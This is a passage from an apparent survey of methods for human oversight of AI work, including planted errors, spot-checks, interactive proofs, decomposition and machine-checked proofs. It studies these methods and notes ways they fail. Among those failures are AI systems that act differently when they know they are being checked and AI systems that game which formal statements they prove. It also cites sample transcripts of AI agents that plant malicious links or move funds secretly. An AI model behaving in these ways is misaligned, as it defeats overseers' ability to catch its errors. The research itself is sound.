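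Suppose a careful check takes 5 cents' worth of a reviewer's effort and always exposes a mistake. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, the bonus for each right answer must exceed 50 cents to make checking worthwhile. If it is wrong one time in a hundred, the bonus must exceed $5, and at one in a thousand, $50. Yin and colleagues proved that for simple bonuses like this, the necessary pay grows at least in proportion to 1/*e*, where *e* is the AI's error rate. More elaborate schemes based on accuracy, including those that pay for accuracy on a random sample, may cost less, but their cost still grows without limit as the AI improves.

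The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises related work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. It concludes from this problem that an organisation may rationally prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people more engaged.

To give reviewers a reason to check, Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant mistakes in a random share of tasks and pay a bonus to reviewers who correct them. With planted mistakes in 5% of tasks, a bonus of just over $1 makes the 5-cent check worthwhile, however rarely the AI makes mistakes. The bonuses cost the employer about 5 cents a task on average.

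The scheme works less well if reviewers can recognise the planted mistakes. It fails if they can do so with certainty without checking, because they can then save their effort for those tasks. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes that the AI made and somebody later corrected. They tested the scheme only with simulated reviewers who respond rationally to pay.

### Planted errors as a measure of the checker

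Planted errors also provide the catch rate that the sampling formulas need. Companies that pay people to label data have long used a similar method. They mix in "gold" items, whose answers are already known, and use the results to screen workers, weight their labels, and set bonuses.

Auditors' own confidence is a poor substitute for such a test. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent on programming tasks. The agent's work was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained defects that caused no visible failure. People who missed these hidden defects were often highly confident. Many had run generic checks that produced no evidence either way, and some had seen evidence of a defect but misread it.

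In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those four points off. They also didn't always act on the errors they noticed. They revised their own ratings in 21% of the cases with a planted error, hardly more than the 17% for correct ones.

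With a catch rate of 44%, a clean sample of 300 would put the upper limit on the error rate at about 2.3%, instead of 1%. But the catch rate is uncertain. If an auditor caught 22 of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 58%, which would put the limit anywhere from 3.3% down to 1.7%. A cautious developer would use the 30% catch rate, and so the 3.3% limit.

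### Whether planted errors keep people alert

People miss more targets in a search when the targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe earlier experiments in which the share of missed targets rose from 10% to between 30% and 40% just because targets became less common. This seems to happen mainly because people demand more evidence before they report a target. Someone reviewing a very reliable AI could likewise miss more of its errors because they are rare.

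Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets help people find rare ones. Students looked for a rare letter among similar ones, such as a T among Ls. In some blocks, the researchers added images that contained the letter, and usually told the students afterwards where it was. In all four experiments, students then found more of the rare letters in the ordinary images. In the third, the share they found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no clear increase in false alarms.

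The benefit was limited to the kind of target that was planted. In the second experiment, students looked for two letters, T and O. When the planted images contained only one of them, students became better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in the third experiment suggests this happened because students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter planted most often. If code reviewers respond the same way, planting only arithmetic bugs would make them look for arithmetic bugs and do little to help them find security flaws. But code is very different from a screen of letters, and reviewers might learn a broader lesson from varied examples.

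An earlier study, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), had less encouraging results. Students did a simplified version of searching breast scans for tumours. In one arrangement, two people read each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person read each image, and the researchers used the time saved to add planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of the two experiments, planting targets increased both hits and false alarms, so people told targets from harmless shapes about equally well under both arrangements. For an overseer, this means that both *s* and *f* rise, while the difference between them changes little.

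The targets in Chen and Howe's images were faint and looked much like the harmless shapes. In the experiments by Becker and colleagues, a student who looked straight at a T could usually tell what it was. Planted errors may therefore help more when people overlook mistakes than when they see mistakes without recognizing them. Failing to recognize mistakes is probably the more common problem for an overseer who knows less than the AI.

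### Fake bombs at airports

Airport security has the longest practical experience with planted errors. In *threat image projection*, software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and afterwards notifies the screener that the item was fake. Many countries require the system, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). At many airports under European Union rules, screeners who find too few of the fake items must retrain and pass a test before returning to work. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted the system compared with those that had not.

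At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of the fake items. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 images, they judged about a third to look wrong in some way. Some items seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and others lay where no attacker would hide them, such as on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images with the item among loose belongings in a tray, but only 8% of those with it in a bag.

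Spotting a badly placed picture does not show that a screener can find a hidden bomb, so the 88% may overestimate the real catch rate. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a report that baggage screeners missed as many as 95% of threats. The two figures come from different tests and are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough that a high score on planted items is weak evidence of safety.

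Unlike airport screeners, who know what a bomb looks like, overseers of AI may not know what its worst mistakes look like. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that errors in AI-generated research may not resemble human errors, and that training on human approval makes the remaining errors harder for people to spot. If so, errors that people invent for a test would be easier to catch than the AI's own. Reusing the AI's past mistakes makes the test more realistic but leaves out the mistakes nobody found.

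How well AI checkers perform also depends on the kind of error. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, so using several different checkers can catch considerably more errors than using one. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting something false. Nobody knows how common such omissions are among the errors in real papers, and Litvak did not count false alarms.

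### Random questions about a single answer

An overseer can also spot-check parts of one long answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* mathematically analyses how a person can question one AI model before deciding whether to accept its claim. In the paper's main example, an AI has drawn up a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. Before the conversation, the organiser lists everything that must be true for the claim to hold, for example that two sessions with the same speaker do not overlap. For ten sessions, there are 100 requirements. The organiser then picks one at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries, compares them with the original records, and repeats.

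If the schedule has a conflict, each draw has at least a 1 in 100 chance of landing on it, whatever the AI replies. If the organiser makes the comparison correctly at least 90% of the time, a faulty schedule passes each check with probability at most 1 − 0.9/100 = 0.991. The organiser starts with a score of 1, divides it by 0.991 after each pass, and rejects the schedule if any check fails. If they are willing to accept one faulty schedule in 20, they accept the schedule when the score reaches 20.

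The paper's first theorem guarantees that the risk is no higher than that, however the AI adapts its answers to earlier questions. For a faulty schedule, the chance of failing a check at least cancels out the gain from passing it, so the score does not rise on average. A score that starts at 1 and does not rise on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20.

Under the second theorem, if enough checks fit into the time available, the chance that the person accepts a true claim is at least the chance that the AI answers every question adequately and the person carries out every check correctly. Longer questioning lowers this guaranteed minimum because it gives the AI and the person more opportunities to make mistakes.

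For the schedule, the two theorems work strongly against each other. The organiser needs 332 passes in a row, but someone who gets each comparison right 90% of the time would almost certainly make a mistake along the way. If only one question in five is drawn at random and the rest follow up on whatever seems suspicious, the number rises to 1,663. Checking all 100 requirements once would be quicker, and a debater who could point to the conflict would spare the organiser even that work.

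Random questions work much better when a single mistake affects many of the possible checks. Suppose an AI multiplies two large tables of numbers (matrices). A well-known test multiplies the AI's result, and separately the original tables, by a random column of zeros and ones. If the AI's result is wrong anywhere, the two outcomes differ at least half the time. In the paper's example, five such tests limit the risk of accepting a wrong result to 3.3%, while a correct result passes at least 91% of the time. Redoing the whole multiplication once leaves a risk of up to 6.2%, because people are more likely to make mistakes in a long calculation. The researchers assumed the human error rates behind these figures, and the advantage disappears if the long calculation is only half as taxing as they assumed.

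To use either theorem, an overseer needs a fixed claim that is definitely true or false, and a known limit on how often a false claim can pass a check. They also need a known limit on how often they will make a mistake, even when the AI words its replies to confuse them. An average success rate from an experiment is not enough. Few of the judgements developers need from people, such as whether a research plan is good, come close to meeting these conditions.

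The researchers have not tested the method on people, but they ran simulations in which one AI model questioned another freely, without the random checks that the theorems require. On 198 difficult science questions, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of the right first answers from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 15% of the wrong ones. On 513 questions from a harder exam, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Free questioning therefore helped Haiku tell right answers from wrong ones on the first set but apparently not on the second, where the answers were harder to check.

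### Mistakes that sampling misses

Spot-checks are a poor defence against rare disasters. If one answer in 100,000 would cause a catastrophe, an overseer needs about 300,000 perfect checks for a 95% chance of catching such an answer, or about a million if each check has a 30% chance of catching a mistake. Checking a larger share of the most dangerous kinds of answer helps, but only if the overseer can tell in advance which kinds those are.

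Spot-checks are also little use for answers that nobody can verify, however much time or expertise they have. The catch rate on such answers may be close to zero, and researchers can't measure it by planting errors, because whoever plants an error has to know that it is one. An AI system that recognises when people are checking it may also behave differently then, so even a perfect sample could misrepresent the rest of its work.

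## Splitting an answer into parts that people or machines can check

Spot-checks achieve little when nobody can judge an answer, however long they spend on it, but somebody may be able to judge its parts. *Decomposition* replaces one judgement that nobody can make reliably with many smaller ones that people can make, then combines them into a verdict on the whole. For example, an auditor cannot tell at a glance whether a company's accounts are right, but can compare each payment with its invoice.

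If the parts of an answer are easier to check than the whole, people should catch more of the mistakes and have less reason to defer to the AI. The conclusion can still be wrong when every part is right, because the split may leave something out or the parts may not support the conclusion.

### A person with many assistants

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed using decomposition to train AI, in a method called *iterated amplification*. A person answers a hard question by asking several copies of an AI easier ones. The AI then learns to give the person's final answer by itself.

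One of their examples is a choice between two designs for a public transport system. People's first impressions may be poor, and it would take ten years to see how each design turned out. The person could split the question like this:

1. To decide which design is better, ask which is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each.
2. To decide which costs less, ask about construction, maintenance and disruption to the city.
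3. To compare construction costs, find similar projects, look up what they cost, and ask how this one differs.

The person then combines the answers from the bottom up. This takes both facts and value judgements, such as how much extra money a more reliable service is worth.

At the start of training, the AI answers at random and is no help, so the person can answer only simple questions. The AI learns to copy those answers. With the AI's help, the person can then answer slightly harder questions, and the AI learns to copy those answers too. If this keeps working, the AI ends up approximating the judgement of an enormous team of copies of the person.

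The person in this scheme relies on the AI having learned to answer the easier questions properly in earlier rounds, and does not check those answers. A mistake the AI learns early can therefore spread to every later answer that depends on it.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five computing problems. In one, the AI had to work out where an item ends up when the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated many times. To find its place after 32 shuffles, one can ask where it is after 16, and then where an item in that place goes after 16 more. The AI learned all five problems almost as quickly as an AI trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of splitting and combining per problem, whereas training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. But a hand-written program, not a person, did the splitting, so the experiment did not test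 whether people can split real questions, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used real people and a realistic task. They trained versions of GPT-3, an early language model, to summarise novels averaging more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into passages, and the model summarised each passage. The model then summarised those summaries in groups, and repeated this until one summary remained.

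People wrote some of the summaries used in training and, in other cases, chose the better of two. They only had to read one passage, or one group of summaries, at a time. Each judgement would have cost more than 50 times as much if it had come from someone who had read the whole book.

Two people read each of 40 popular new books and rated its summaries from 1 to 7. The best model's summaries got a 6 just over 5% of the time and a 5 just over 15% of the time, but on average they were much worse than summaries written by people. Summaries of whole books also scored well below the summaries at any single stage. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate from one stage to the next.

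One reason for the problem is that people compared each summary only with the text it directly summarised. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of other summaries, so people were deferring to the model about what the book said. They could approve a summary that accurately repeated a mistake from an earlier one.

Mistakes could also enter at the lowest level without anybody being careless. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and described a request for "her hand in marriage". A judge who saw only the passage could easily have agreed. The final summary can also miss a major theme of the book without any such mistake. For example, resentment might build up through dozens of small details, each too minor to include in a chapter's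 summary.

The stages do let a reader who doubts a particular fact trace it back through the summaries to the original passage.

### How small errors add up

Suppose an answer depends on 100 steps, and each has an independent 1% chance of containing a mistake that nobody notices. The chance that all 100 are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For that to reach 95%, the chance of an unnoticed mistake in each step would have to fall to about 1 in 2,000.

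The number of overlooked mistakes depends on how often the AI is wrong and how many of its mistakes the overseer catches. If an AI has an independent 5% chance of getting each step of a 100-step answer wrong, and the overseer catches and corrects 80% of the mistakes, an average of 1% of steps will still be wrong, and the chance that all 100 are right is 37%. Each check may be quick, but a hundred of them can take longer than anyone is willing to work, so the overseer might accept some steps unread. If the overseer accepts half of them unread and checks the rest as before, an average of 3% will be wrong, and the chance that all 100 are right falls to 5%.

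False alarms add up too. Suppose an overseer checks every step, catches 80% of mistakes and wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps. If one rejected step is enough to reject the answer, the overseer accepts only 37% of fully correct answers and 7% of answers with one mistake, an acceptance gap of 0.29. If a second person rechecks each rejected step, and the answer fails only when both people reject the same step, they accept 99% of fully correct answers and 36% of answers with one mistake, a gap of 0.63.

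This improvement assumes that the two people make their mistakes independently. If each check misses 10% of mistakes for unrelated reasons, two checks miss 1% and three miss 0.1%. But if 5% of mistakes are of a kind that no checker can recognise, more checks will never bring the share missed below 5%.

Copies of one AI model are especially likely to share such blind spots. In the study by Shi and colleagues, even two models from different companies made more similar mistakes than people and a model did. If mistakes tend to occur together, the chance that an answer contains none is higher than 37%, but cross-checks are less likely to find any it does contain.

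### When the AI splits the question

Xu and colleagues, who found almost no benefit from sending doubtful questions to people, also tested decomposition. They used the 122 questions on which their AI, GPT-5-mini, had shown unusually low confidence. GPT-5-mini split each question into subtasks, answered them, and rated its confidence in each answer. It sent the subtasks where its confidence was below 80% to people for help, then combined all the answers into a final one.

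The table shows the number of questions answered correctly. The last column describes a larger set of 195 questions, which includes pilot rounds.

| Questions | Total | People alone | People with subtasks | AI alone | Subtasks sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (obscure facts) | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 | 49% |
| QuALITY (long stories) | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 0.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 33% |
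| BIG-Bench (puzzles) | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 23% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 21% |
| Deception transcripts | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 | 5% |
| All | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 | 20% |

Accuracy was higher than for people working alone by 10 percentage points on FACTS Search, 25 on QuALITY and 18 on Humanity's Last Exam, but almost 42 points lower on GPQA Diamond. These differences come from very few questions (the gain on FACTS Search amounts to two), so the reasons for them are more informative than their size.

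FACTS Search is the best case for decomposition. Many of its questions link several facts, for example by asking who joined a council in the year that two other things happened. People could look up, one at a time, the facts the AI was unsure of. The two successes on Humanity's Last Exam were similar, and one concerned a particular note in a Scarlatti sonata.

Decomposition improved results on QuALITY mostly by replacing people's judgement with the AI's. GPT-5-mini sent people almost none of the subtasks, and the final answers were right exactly as often as the AI's own.

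Most of the GPQA questions did not divide into separate lookups. Someone working out how to make a molecule, for example, may have to consider its symmetry, its measured spectrum and the possible reactions together. On some of these questions, GPT-5-mini answered every subtask with at least 90% confidence and asked people nothing. Its final answer was still wrong, and the step that combined the subtask answers had no way to detect the error.

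People were supposed to judge whether the AI assistant in each deception transcript was behaving suspiciously, but the subtasks left that question out. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini split this into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. In another, an AI agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the 14 subtasks covered things like spreadsheet columns and payment checks.

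The paper's introduction reports no change on these transcripts, but its detailed results show that the number of right answers fell from nine to zero. Guessing would have got about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so the score of zero suggests that many of the combined answers did not address the question.

The paper is also inconsistent about whether people saw the AI's answers. According to its description of the interface, the AI's proposed answer appeared with each subtask, but its analysis of overreliance assumes that people worked without seeing those answers. This matters because people with subtasks corrected about as many of the AI's mistakes as people working alone (20.5% and 19.3%). If the AI's answers were hidden, that may be why people did not follow them; otherwise, there must be another reason.

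### Subtasks with the answers filled in

Shi and colleagues tried to keep people aware of the original question. In their version, Google's Gemini 3 Flash first stated the overall aim and explained how each subtask served it. Gemini filled in the answers it was confident about, which people could change, and people answered the other subtasks themselves. Gemini then split the unresolved parts further or combined the answers into a final response for the person to review.

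People's overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but their correction rate fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. All of the improvement came from questions that Gemini got right, where people's accuracy rose by 11.5 points. The share of all questions that people got right and Gemini got wrong fell from 13.2% to about 8%. The people with and without help may have differed in other ways, as with the candidate answers in the same study.

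On CulturalBench, a set of questions about customs around the world, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions. Someone who changes none of the entries defers just as much as someone who accepts the whole answer at once, though the record looks like a careful review.

One example shows how this can steer people. They chose between two replies to a user who worried that writing for streaming audiences had changed the art. Three people working alone chose reply A, which the user had preferred. Three others saw subtasks, such as which reply was more empathetic and which was better overall, with "B" filled in for both. All three chose B, even though they took longer (57 to 347 seconds, compared with 27 to 80 for the people working alone).

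Splitting can also hide a right answer. Gemini correctly identified a Danish film director from a chain of birth years, but people saw only its subtasks, not its conclusion. Three people each started from a different filled-in fact and ended with a different wrong director. One of them had the right name on the screen early on but later dropped it. Both examples were picked from the questions where assistance had the largest effects, so they are not typical.

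An overseer could avoid some of these problems by writing the list of subtasks before seeing the AI's work, as the organiser did in the conference-schedule example. This prevented the AI from leaving out an awkward requirement. Leaving the boxes blank would also force people to form their own view, but it would take much more of their time. Neither change helps if people cannot judge the subtasks.

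### Parts that still need judgement

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* considers a case where that is likely. Suppose AI agents do most of the research on whether a new AI system is safe, and people have to combine the results to estimate how likely it is that the system is secretly pursuing its own aims. As part of this, they might have to judge how much an experiment on a small model with a deliberately added flaw reveals about the new system, and experts could disagree about that even after reading the whole experiment.

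The paper argues that existing scalable oversight methods assume a person can judge each part clearly and correctly. Splitting an answer into parts can still help if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true of this kind of research.

Combining the parts is also difficult. Suppose ten experiments each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that makes every experiment miss the flaw, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5%. An overseer who checked each experiment separately might still find no fault in any of them.

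AI research may have more of these hidden connections than human research, because the agents share training data and often the same underlying model. The paper suggests having AI condense a large body of research into a few new results that people could examine properly. Asking an AI to pick the most important existing papers would be easier, but people would have to trust its choice.

### Proofs that a machine checks

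Errors need not accumulate if a machine can check every part against a fixed rule. A *proof assistant*, such as the widely used Lean, is software for writing definitions, theorems and proofs in a form that allows this checking.

One example is the proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. An even number is by definition twice a whole number, so we can write the two numbers as 2*m* and 2*n*. Their sum is 2*m* + 2*n*, which equals 2(*m* + *n*), and that is also twice a whole number. In Lean, the person writing the proof has to justify each step by a definition, an accepted rule or an earlier theorem. A small program called the kernel then checks each step and rejects the proof if any step does not follow.

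AI systems have written convincing but false proofs in ordinary prose. A proof assistant's kernel checks every step, so it does not matter how convincing a proof looks or how many failed attempts the AI made first. In effect, the deference rate is zero, the catch rate is close to one and the false-rejection rate is close to zero. The remaining risk is a fault in the kernel, which people reduce by keeping the kernel small and running separately written checkers on the same proof.

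Machine checking also works at a scale that human readers cannot match, because the kernel applies the same rules to every line, however long the proof is. Reading a proof of ten million lines at one line a second would take a person more than a year of full-time work. A reader who overlooked a mistake in only one line in a million could still miss ten mistakes.

The same approach works for software, because a program's behaviour follows exact rules, but it used to take too much expert labour for most projects. Proving the security of seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. If an AI writes the proof instead, experts avoid much of this work, and the proof checker's kernel still checks every step.

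### Whether the statement means what people think

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to judge whether the statement expresses what they meant. For a famous theorem, this takes much less work than reading a long proof, because mathematicians have long agreed on what the theorem means. Fermat's last theorem, for example, states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. A reader of a formal proof would have to check that Lean's definitions of these terms match the usual ones, and that the proof relies on no extra assumptions.

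New statements are riskier. Suppose a bank wants proof that its software never lets a customer withdraw more than the balance. Somebody writes the condition in Lean as "balance − withdrawal ≥ 0", using whole numbers that start at zero. Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for these numbers because there is nothing lower, so the condition is true of every withdrawal, however large. An AI could prove it in one line and the kernel would accept the proof, but the software could still let customers overdraw their accounts.

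The statement can also be correct but narrower than people assume. Suppose a proof shows that a program for opening image files cannot crash with a memory error on any file up to a set size. This would be a strong guarantee, since ordinary testing could not cover every such file. But the program could still crash on larger files, or show the wrong picture without crashing.

Someone who reads only that the program is "formally verified" might assume the proof covers these too, much as some people in the study by Kim and colleagues trusted an answer just because it had links.

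Overseers therefore still have to check the formal statement, but it is usually much shorter than the proof. If an AI writes both and people accept them unread, they are deferring to the AI on the one thing the proof checker cannot check, which is whether the statement matches what they meant. Training could make this worse. If an AI is rewarded for every statement it proves and can choose the statements, it could learn to write ones that are easy to prove and only look like what people wanted.

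### Questions without a formal statement

Many of the judgements that developers need from people cannot be stated formally and proved. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* distinguishes "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from "fuzzy" ones, which do not. Proving a theorem is a crisp task, while deciding what a research paper implies or whether a plan is worth two years' work is a fuzzy one.

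Other questions have clear answers that depend on facts about the world. An engineer can prove that a bridge will hold if the steel has a certain strength and the traffic stays below a certain weight, but someone still has to test the steel and estimate the traffic. The biologist choosing between three proteins has a harder problem, because a proof would need an accurate description of how each protein behaves in a living cell, which is what the biologist is trying to find out.

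Formal proof can still settle parts of such questions. In a drug trial, a proof could show that a program calculates the average difference between two groups of patients as specified. Reviewers would then have more time to check whether the groups were comparable and whether the trial measured the right thing. Those questions were probably the hardest to check already, and the proof does not make them easier.
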